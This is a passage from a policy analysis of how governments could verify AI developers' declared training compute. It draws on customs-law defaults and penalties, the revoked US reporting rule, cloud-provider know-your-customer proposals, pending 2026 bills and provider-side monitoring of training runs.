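| What the developer can document | Number format | Utilisation | Total in FLOP |
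|---|---|---|---|
| Number format and utilisation | 16-bit (documented) | 40% (documented) | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Number format only | 16-bit (documented) | 60% (assumed) | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Neither | 8-bit (assumed) | 60% (assumed) | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The developer stays below the American threshold if it has good logs, but otherwise has the legal duties that apply to a model three times as large. It could avoid those duties by producing the records, which it has and the authority does not. In the rare case where a developer's true total is above the default, it would still gain by claiming to have lost its logs, so the law should also make it an offence to use a default that the developer knows is too low.

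CBAM also lets importers combine measured and default figures. If a steelmaker has measured its own emissions but not those of a precursor (an input such as the pig iron it bought), the importer can use a default for the precursor alone. The same approach would suit a company that refines someone else's model. It could declare its own compute from its logs and use a default for the original training if the first developer never published a total.

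Setting a default figure requires at least one reliable number. Customs can weigh the steel, but the chip count for a run has to come from whoever owns or rents out the chips. If a developer owns its chips and hides some of them, the default will be too low by the same proportion.

### Penalties that depend on fault

A default value can deal with missing records, but false records need penalties. US customs law has a detailed scale of penalties for false statements about imported goods. Importers must use reasonable care when describing and valuing goods, and generally must keep the supporting records for five years. Officers X-ray or open only a small percentage of arriving containers, so customs relies heavily on the threat of a later audit.

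The main civil penalties are in section 1592 of the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*. The section bars anyone from bringing in goods by means of a material false statement or omission, meaning one that matters to how customs treats the goods. The ban applies even if the government loses no money. Clerical errors and mistakes of fact are not violations unless they are part of a pattern of negligence.

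The maximum penalty depends on the degree of fault and on whether the importer reported the problem before learning of a formal investigation. The table shows the maximum penalties for goods with a dutiable value of $100,000 that would sell for $150,000 in the United States. In the middle column, the false statement reduced the duty by $5,000, which the importer must pay in addition to the penalty.

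| Fault | Maximum if $5,000 of duty was lost | Maximum if no duty was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Gross negligence | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Negligence | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Fraud, disclosed first | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Negligence or gross negligence, disclosed first | Interest on $5,000 | Nothing |

When a false declaration does not affect the duty owed, the law bases the penalties for negligence on the value of the goods. In this example, those penalties are higher than when the importer underpaid. The right-hand column is the relevant one for compute, since a false declaration of training compute would not usually reduce anyone's tax bill.

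The government must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence. For negligence, it need only prove that the statement was false, and the importer must then show that it was not careless. *19 USC 1592 Customs Penalties*, a page by Great Lakes Customs Law, a firm that defends importers, adds that individual officers, employees and agents can also be liable.

A compute law could apply the same percentages to the cost of the training run instead of the value of the goods. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer used the wrong chip speed in its calculation and declared 6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^26. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, the run cost about $84 million. The maximum penalty would be about $17 million for negligence, $34 million for gross negligence and $84 million for fraud. Unlike a fixed fine, these amounts would rise as training runs became more expensive.

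If the developer reported the mistake before any investigation, it would pay nothing if it had been negligent and $8.4 million if it had committed fraud. This seems to benefit the authority, which might otherwise never have found the error. The negligence rule also suits compute well, because the authority would have to prove only that the total was wrong. The developer, which has the logs, would have to show how it had calculated the total.

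A developer could abuse prior disclosure by declaring too little compute, releasing the model without the required safety tests, earning money from it for a year and then confessing. Customs law limits this kind of abuse by collecting the unpaid duty in every case. A compute law would need a similar rule, such as making the developer withdraw the model until it has done the tests.

### Missing imports in China

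It is hard to know how often people lie on customs forms, because successful lies go undetected. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004) addressed this problem by comparing Hong Kong's records of exports to mainland China with China's records of the same goods as imports. Importers owed Chinese taxes on the amount they declared to China, so they had a reason to understate it.

They compared the two records for 1,663 products in 1998 and tested whether the gap between them grew with the tax:

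log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China) = α + β × tax rate

The tax rate is the Chinese tariff plus value-added tax, which together averaged 36%. If nobody evaded tax, β should be about zero. Fisman and Wei estimated it at 2.93, which means the ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports was about 3% higher for each additional percentage point of tax, and about a third higher for ten additional points.

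Much of the evasion seems to have involved declaring goods as similar products with lower taxes. The gap for a product was larger when similar products were taxed less. After accounting for this, Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers understated the total quantity of goods. In 1996, within narrow categories of furniture, the gap was 64% larger for the most heavily taxed items than for the most lightly taxed. After China introduced uniform furniture taxes in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3%.

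Evasion hardly responded to tax at low rates, increased steeply above the median rate of 34%, and then levelled off somewhat. That would make sense if cheating has a fixed downside, such as the risk of a penalty, which is worth accepting only when enough tax is at stake.

Most of what Hong Kong sent to China originally came from elsewhere, and Chinese customs sometimes recorded these goods as Hong Kong's own. On average, China even recorded more imports than Hong Kong recorded direct exports, so the study cannot measure total evasion. The link with tax rates is more believable, because the same rate applied wherever the goods came from, so confusion about origin should not have been greater for highly taxed products. The link also disappeared for products fully exempt from tariffs, which supports the evasion explanation. A comparison of changes between 1997 and 1998 gave a similar result,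 though it explained very little of the variation.

The 3% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI developers, which are few and closely watched, but the effect probably runs in the same direction. If crossing a threshold brings expensive safety duties, a developer just above it has a strong reason to report a lower total, while one far above or far below it gains much less from a small lie.

A developer can reclassify computing work in several ways without hiding any chips. If the law excluded failed experiments and reusable synthetic data, as Erben and colleagues recommend, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to put work into those categories. Counting neighbouring categories in the same way would remove that reason, as the uniform tax did for furniture, but the total would then include work that has little effect on what the finished model can do.

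Fisman and Wei could detect the missing imports only because Hong Kong kept a second record, and exporters there had little reason to falsify it to evade a Chinese tax. For a developer that rents its chips, the provider's invoices are a comparable record of chip-hours, but they don't show which category the work belongs in.

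## The cancelled US duty on developers to report large training runs

The American duty on AI developers to report their largest training runs lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden created it with Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In between, the Commerce Department drafted a detailed rule for the reports, but it never took effect. The draft shows that the government planned to rely almost entirely on developers to report truthfully.

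### A survey power from defence law

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or intending to, had to describe their training, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security.

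Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained the legal basis in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The Act lets the government demand reports, require companies to keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. It also expressly allows the government to study whether American industry can support the national defence, and the Bureau already surveyed other industries under this power.

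The Bureau argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and satellites were already using AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. It also wanted to know what dangerous abilities developers had found in testing, in case an adversary used them.

### What developers would have sent

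The rule would have covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A separate survey was to handle the order's lower threshold of 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A foreign developer that rented American chips from abroad would not have had to report, although a separate proposal of January 2024 would have made cloud providers report such customers.

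For clusters, the threshold was a top speed of 10^20 operations per second across machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The rule did not specify the number format for measuring this speed. A cluster of Nvidia H100s would need about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold at 16-bit speed, but only about 50,500 at 8-bit.

A developer would first email the Bureau to say that it had or planned a run or cluster above the threshold. The Bureau would then send questions. The deadlines were as follows.

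| Filing | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to the Bureau's questions | 30 days |
| Corrected version of an incomplete filing | 14 days |
| Answers to follow-up questions | 7 days, unless the Bureau allowed longer |

A developer could plan and finish a run between two filing dates, despite the requirement for six months' warning. For example, if it decided on 20 April to start training on 1 May, using a cluster exactly at the hardware threshold and at 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10^26 operations after 29 days. The developer would not have to report it until 15 July, and would then have another 30 days to answer questions.

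The Bureau had to ask about training activities and their security, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It could also ask about other risks. But the rule did not expressly require developers to report a run's total compute. The Bureau learned from a notice only that the run was above 10^26, unless it asked for the figure and the calculation behind it.

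Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and the rule counted this as two operations. That settled a technical question that could otherwise have led to disputes over a factor of two. The rule also defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data, including later refinement. It did not specify whether to count the compute used to generate that data, which was nearly all of the compute in AlphaGo Zero's case. It was also unclear on whether to add separate stages together. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for refinement could have argued that it had done two runs, both below the threshold.

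### Companies with nothing to report

A company that had filed a notice and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could have stopped until it had something to report again.

These statements resemble the negative certificates that chemical importers sign, but only companies that had already reported something would have made them. A company that had never filed would not have had to send the Bureau a statement, so its silence would have been consistent with either a true total of 9 × 10^25 or a hidden run of 2 × 10^26.

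The Bureau could have asked more companies with little added burden. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It could have required every developer plausibly close to the thresholds to sign a statement that it was below them.

The Bureau put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two working weeks for one person every quarter. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year, which is 0.1% of Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for a training run at the threshold. If there were fewer companies, each one's share would be larger, but still small compared with the cost of training.

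### What the Bureau received

Companies reported under the order, but not under the proposed rule. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register notice confirms that the Bureau collected information through the survey, and it excuses companies that completed the survey from reporting the same facts again. The notice does not give the number of replies or their contents.

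The survey reached only companies the Bureau already knew about. The rule would have fixed this by requiring each developer to come forward, but the quarterly reports never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, two months before the revocation.

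### No routine check

The proposed rule did not provide for audits, a programme of inspections or comparison with cloud providers' records. The Bureau would have sent back incomplete filings, but the rule had no procedure for detecting a complete filing that was false. The Defense Production Act did let the government inspect records and premises, so the Bureau could have investigated a developer, but it would first have needed a reason to suspect that developer.

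The cluster reports would have helped a little. The Bureau could have used a cluster's top speed to work out the most training it could do in a quarter, and then asked the owner what the cluster had done. But the owner would not have had to name its customers or say how long each had used the machines. A developer could also have avoided the cluster reports by training for longer on a smaller cluster, as in the earlier example.

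The rule itself set no penalty for a false report. Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully failing to file a required report can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. An executive might well fear prison, but $10,000 is trivial to a company that spends $70 million on a training run. These penalties also require intent, so a developer that carelessly used the wrong chip speed when calculating its compute, and did not report, would probably have faced no penalty. Customs law, by contrast, penalises importers for negligence.

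### Objections to the reports

Republican critics of the order argued that it stretched a law about defence production to regulate commercial software. The Bureau has a fair answer, because the Act covers studies of industry as well as orders for weapons, and defines national defence to include homeland security and help for critical infrastructure. The objection is stronger against permanent quarterly reports on the safety of chatbots than against a single survey. No court ruled on it, because the rule never became final.

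When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the reports were vital to ensuring that models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. That is a good reason for the government to collect the information. But the more the reports served general public safety, the less they resembled a survey of defence suppliers. A statute written for AI would have avoided this problem.

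Keeping the reports secret was a more practical worry. Developers would have had to tell the government their plans for the next six months, how they protected their models and what dangerous abilities they had found. This information would be valuable to a thief or a competitor. The Bureau called it "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Act forbids publishing it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

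That protection also prevents outsiders from checking declarations. A campaign group traced Lumber Liquidators' flooring back to Russian loggers, but nobody outside the government could have compared a secret compute report with other evidence. Publishing only the developer's name and a range for its training compute would reveal much less than the full answers, but would still give employees and competitors a figure they could dispute.

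Some supporters wanted the rule to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, recommended more extensive quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. The last two would have addressed the rule's main weakness, its reliance on developers' own filings. Employees could have revealed runs that a developer left out, and a registry would have given the authority an independent count of chips.

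The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation, and Trump did so on his first day in office. He could cancel the duty to declare compute on his own because it depended on an executive order, whereas an importer's duty to declare wood is in a statute that only Congress can repeal. For the same reason, a later president could easily revive the duty by ordering a similar survey, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

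### Bills that use compute without collecting it

A month before the revocation, five senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a statutory replacement, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models and would have required data centres with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second to report to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office would also have reviewed models before release, with the power to forbid their release, and set know-your-customer standards for chip sellers and cloud providers that deal with foreigners. The bill lapsed two weeks after it was proposed, when that Congress ended.

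The main current proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it closes the gap between training stages by counting the original training and refinement together. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for refinement would be above the threshold.

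The bill uses compute to determine which developers have duties, but they would not have to declare their total training compute. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to publish a report on matters such as the model's intended use and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register with the Commerce Department, giving their addresses, owners and contacts. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements in the public report applies only to subjects the report must cover, so a false compute figure that a developer volunteered might not be covered.

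The bill gives developers a strong reason to count compute carefully. A developer that breaks the transparency rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the penalty clause does not require intent. If a developer wrongly concluded that its model was below the threshold and sold it for 100 days without a report, it would risk a $100 million penalty, more than Heim and Koessler's estimate of the training cost. However, someone would have to notice the mistake. The bill requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year and open their records to it, but the auditor's job is to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Checking the compute total too would require little extra access.

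Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so it could not respond to more efficient training by covering smaller runs.

Another bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, measures compute in money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to systems that cost over $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but it will buy more as computing gets cheaper. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and require companies to report serious incidents to the department within 15 days. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, Commerce would choose which models to cover by their capabilities rather than compute, according to the Gladewater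 Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

None of these bills had become law by 1 December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined package ready for a vote in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The changes would expand incident reports and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

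The industry's main concern is now state law. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), while the trade group CCIA wants a single national standard. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

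### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system.

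None of the four layers concerns the amount of compute. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", but sets no compute threshold to define them. The companies do not commit to telling the government about a planned training run, its size or the cluster it will use. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The auditors report to the board committee and assess whether the controls work as intended. They might see training logs while doing this, but the accord gives them no reason to add up the compute.

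The accord could still lead to a legal duty. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that copied the four layers would give auditors a permanent place inside the developers, but it would need an extra clause to require the auditors to verify a compute total. It would also need to cover cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which did not sign.

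## Cloud providers as declarants

A cloud provider's bills record the chips a developer rents, so a law could require the provider to declare large training runs, either instead of the developer or as a check on the developer's own declaration. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security on 29 January 2024, proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those that train powerful models. The Bureau proposed reports by developers about seven months later.

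The proposal carried out two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, number 13984, on 19 January 2021, because hackers abroad were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training. Both orders relied on a law that gives the president emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, so the duties covered only foreign customers.

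The later rule for developers covered almost exactly the group that the cloud rule left out, so the Bureau would rarely have had two declarations of the same training run to compare. Tax authorities rely heavily on third-party reports for this kind of check.

### Identifying the customer

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text of a proposed rule that would require every American provider to run a written customer identification program. The provider would first have to establish whether a customer is American, which means asking about its beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of the customer or have substantial control over it. If the customer and all of these owners are American, the account would be exempt.

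For anyone else, the provider collects a name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses used for access. It verifies the customer's identity before opening the account and keeps the records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used. Its program must specify when the provider will refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer it cannot identify. The requirements apply to accounts of any size, so a foreign student renting one small server goes through the same basic process as a laboratory renting 20,000 chips.

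Once a year, the provider certifies that its program meets the rule. The certification describes how the provider verifies identities and detects training runs it may have to report. It also gives the number of customers, the number of foreign accounts whose holders remain unverified, and the date the provider will close each of those accounts if verification fails. This is more useful than the single sentence that chemical importers sign, because it gives the authority details to follow up on. If a provider reports 4,000 unverified accounts, for example, the authority can ask about them.

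The duties extend to foreign resellers, which rent American computing capacity and rent it out to their own customers. The provider must ensure that each reseller has an identification program, certify this yearly, and produce the written program within ten days if the Commerce Department asks. If the provider knows that a reseller has not corrected the faults it found, the provider must end the relationship within 30 days. The provider is therefore responsible for checks made by another company, often in a country where American officials cannot easily carry out inspections.

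### The report on a training run

The provider must report a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report is due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it. The definition of knowledge comes from export-control rules and includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can't escape the duty by deliberately not asking. A foreign reseller has 15 days to report to the provider, which must forward the report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction.

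Signing a contract can count as the transaction, so the provider's report may arrive before training starts. In the earlier example of a run that started on 1 May, the developer's report was not due until 15 July. If a foreign company had signed a contract with an American provider on 20 April for the same run, the provider's report would have been due on 5 May, four days after training began.

The table lists what the report must contain and where a provider would probably have to look for it.

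| Item | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Names of the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner | Identity check |
| Address, country of incorporation and location of the training request | Identity check and access logs |
| Means and source of payment | Billing records |
| Email address and phone number | Account records |
| Internet addresses, with the date and time of each access | Access logs |
| Estimated number of operations in the run | Chip-hours give a range; the customer knows the plan |
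| Expected start and completion dates | Contract or customer |
| Training practices, including the main type of AI chip | Contract for the chip; customer for the rest |
| Policies for storing and protecting the trained model's weights | Customer, and the provider for its own systems |
| Security incidents in the past four years, such as unauthorised access to weights or source code | Customer, and the provider for its own systems |

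Unlike the developers' rule, this one expressly requires the provider to report the amount of compute. The provider must certify that the whole report is true, correct and complete, even though it relies on the customer for several items, much as a chemical importer relies on a foreign supplier. A provider that discovers an error has 15 days to file a correction.

The rule sets no compute threshold and leaves the technical conditions to later notices, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order.

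### Assessments, penalties and present status

The Commerce Department could assess a provider's compliance every year, or whenever it considered the provider risky, and could ask for an audit. This was an improvement on the developers' rule, which had no routine checks. But the assessments focused on the provider's identification program, and the rule didn't require anyone to recalculate a training run's reported compute from the provider's usage data. A provider with excellent identity checks might well have passed despite reporting the wrong compute total.

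The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $70 million training run, the maximum would be $140 million. A developer that wilfully failed to report under the Defense Production Act faced a fine of $10,000. The civil penalty did not require intent, while wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A provider with an approved program against abuse of its services could get an exemption from the identification duties, but not from the training report.

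The rule is not in force. AGORA still listed it as a proposal when it copied the text in March 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the main legal basis for the training reports and the duties on resellers. The revocation did not affect his own 2021 order, from which the Bureau of Industry and Security derives the basic duty to identify foreign customers, so the Department could revive that part of the rule more easily than the part about compute.

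The Bureau has since focused on the chips. In May 2025 it warned that supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that trains models for a company based in China is a red flag for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Bureau had earlier advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, but a November 2026 rule requires licences for some chips that foreign data centres use to serve Chinese companies.

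### California's version

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included a similar duty. The duty applied to operators of clusters with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. If a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill (more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million), the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose. The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep access logs, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

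California's clause was better targeted than the federal proposal. It included American customers, who do much of the largest-scale training, and left out small customers, such as a student with one server. But the operator only had to keep its records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request, so the attorney general would have had to suspect something first. A better law would combine California's choice of customers with the federal proposal's 15-day report.

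Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how they were used, and he did not specifically criticise the clause on clusters.

### Know-your-customer checks for large users

Both drafts draw partly on banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar checks for customers that use about as much compute as the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The government would review the threshold regularly.

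Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access. Suppose the threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and the provider assumed 8-bit numbers and 60% utilisation because it did not know the actual figures. A customer with 20,000 H100s would trigger the warnings on days 25 and 39 and reach the assumed threshold on day 49. If its run actually used 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it would take 146 days to reach the threshold. The provider would have required the identity checks about three months early, which is a minor error.

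The checks would cover the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners, and the general purpose of the work. The provider would then watch for use that did not fit that purpose, and report customers that matched a government high-risk profile, for example because they were on a trade blacklist, had unclear funding, or wanted far more compute than current leading models require. This is a sensible way to find suspicious customers, but it would not provide a second compute figure for ordinary ones.

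Heim and colleagues propose a larger part for providers, with four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would retain usage data that investigators may need. As verifiers, they would check whether a customer's compute use matches its declaration, such as a claim to have trained several small models rather than one large one. As enforcers, they would refuse or cut off compute to customers that break the rules.

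Verification and enforcement matter most for compute declarations. Verification would give the authority evidence that does not come from the developer. Enforcement would act as the equivalent of a border check, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes. Heim and colleagues would extend the scheme to American developers, but note that this would probably need new legislation because the emergency powers behind the federal proposal apply only to foreigners.

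Regulators would also need to enforce a duty on cloud providers to declare compute. US regulators did not enforce bank reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim report that a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. The table summarises their findings.

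| Data | What the data can show | Can the customer falsify or disguise them? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, much of them |
| Chip type, number of chips, hours rented | The most work the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between machines | How hard the machines work, and which work together | Partly, but the job probably runs more slowly |
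| Activity of each chip and its memory | Utilisation and signs of the type of job | Partly, but the job probably runs more slowly |
| Code, training data and settings | The exact nature of the job | Providers normally cannot see these |

Providers already collect the data in the first three rows, and some also collect the data in the fourth.

Providers can use these records for what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest version uses only the bill. For 20,000 H100s over 90 days, the bill shows 43.2 million chip-hours. The customer could have performed at most 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, assuming every chip ran nonstop at its top 8-bit speed. This limit is five times the 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example. For a closer estimate, the provider can read counters built into the chips or estimate their activity from power use. The power-based estimate has to be calibrated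 for each type of chip because power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

As with the chip-hour exemption suggested for certifications, the bill alone is enough to dismiss most customers.

### Telling training from other work

A large compute total may come from one training run, several smaller ones or a model answering users' questions. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to use tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside. A model that serves the public has to exchange data with its users constantly.

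Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Researchers used data from more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to train classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. However, researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate could be too high, because a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were reportable, would wrongly flag about 50 that were not. The provider would do better to ask customers in advance what they plan to run, and use the classifier to decide whom to question.

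Models such as DeepSeek's R1 used a larger share of their compute for refinement, which has probably made it harder for cloud providers to tell training from inference. In much of this refinement, the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and the model is trained on the scores. Producing an answer takes the same computation in training as it does for a user, so it may look like inference on a provider's monitoring tools. A lack of outside traffic would still hint at training, but the provider would also see little outside traffic when a company runs a finished model for internal use.

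Confidential computing might eventually settle such questions. The chip runs the job in a sealed environment and issues a signed statement of facts about it, such as how much compute it used, without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

### Runs split between providers

Each provider sees only its own machines. A developer could train on 20,000 H100s at one company for 90 days, then copy the half-finished model to another company and continue there for 90 more. Each provider would record 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but training the model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 in total. Bank customers did something similar, called structuring, when they split cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

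Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total compute used. A law could, for instance, require a report on anyone whose rented cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP within a year. The developer in this example would meet that threshold at both companies on its first day, and the authority could add the two totals.

This works only if both reports name the same customer. The developer might use two shell companies, which checks on beneficial owners would help to detect. Egan and Heim also suggest that providers compare their customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. Because antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, they ask the US authorities for guidance. If every provider reported its largest customers to the same authority,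 that authority could match the customers itself.

Resale causes a similar problem. The provider may see one very large customer, the reseller, without knowing whether one developer or 500 small businesses use the machines. The federal proposal would require foreign resellers to identify their own customers and report those customers' training runs. Measurements in the data centre cannot fully replace those reports.

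### Privacy, cost and foreign rivals

The industry objected most to the identity checks. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) argued that to verify who is foreign, providers would probably have to collect and keep information on every customer, including Americans. It also complained that the rule offered no safe harbour, a set of steps that would guarantee compliance. The exemption for programs against abuse fell short of this because it depended on a decision by the Secretary of Commerce. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer requirements costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order.

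These are good arguments against checking everyone who rents a server, but they are much weaker against checking the few customers that rent thousands of chips. These companies negotiate contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and Egan and Heim point out that providers probably already investigate them to make sure they can pay. A duty to declare compute does not require the rest of the identification program.

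Foreign customers might still prefer a provider whose government doesn't require these checks. Businesses raised this concern in 2021, when the Bureau of Industry and Security first asked for comments, though they mainly objected to its power to restrict accounts. Egan and Heim accept that American providers could lose business if the United States acts alone, and that the government would then know less about the customers who left. They want other countries to adopt the same checks, if necessary under threat of losing access to American chips. Heim and colleagues warn that this threat could damage the American chip industry. They suggest a milder arrangement, in which providers report customers from an allied country to that country's government, which then shares some of the information.

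### Providers that are not independent

If the law counted only outside renters as customers, companies that train AI in their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, would not have to report that training. Heim and colleagues would therefore count internal use too. That closes the legal gap, but when Google's cloud business declares Google DeepMind's compute, Google is still reporting on itself. To check such declarations, an authority would need evidence from another source, such as a register of chip sales.

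A provider that has invested in its customer is only partly independent. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for such partners to collude on false reports, since both sides gain from rapid progress. The federal proposal recognised such deals with the example of an American company that pays for part of its stake in a foreign developer with credits for computing time. If the company has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a model of concern, it must report the deal, so the report still comes from the investor.

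Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, perhaps as a condition of an operating licence. Ordinary accounting might also help, because a provider that left out a third of a developer's chip-hours would have to omit or mislabel the matching revenue in its accounts, and so deceive or involve more of its staff and auditors. Computing credits weaken this safeguard because less cash changes hands, so a law should require providers to declare chip-hours whether or not the customer paid for them.

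## The EU notification duty and the US state laws

The European Union's AI Act requires developers, but not cloud providers, to declare their training compute. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. The declaration gives a public authority an actual figure in FLOP. The California and New York laws also use a compute threshold, but each company determines for itself whether it meets the threshold.

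### Who must notify

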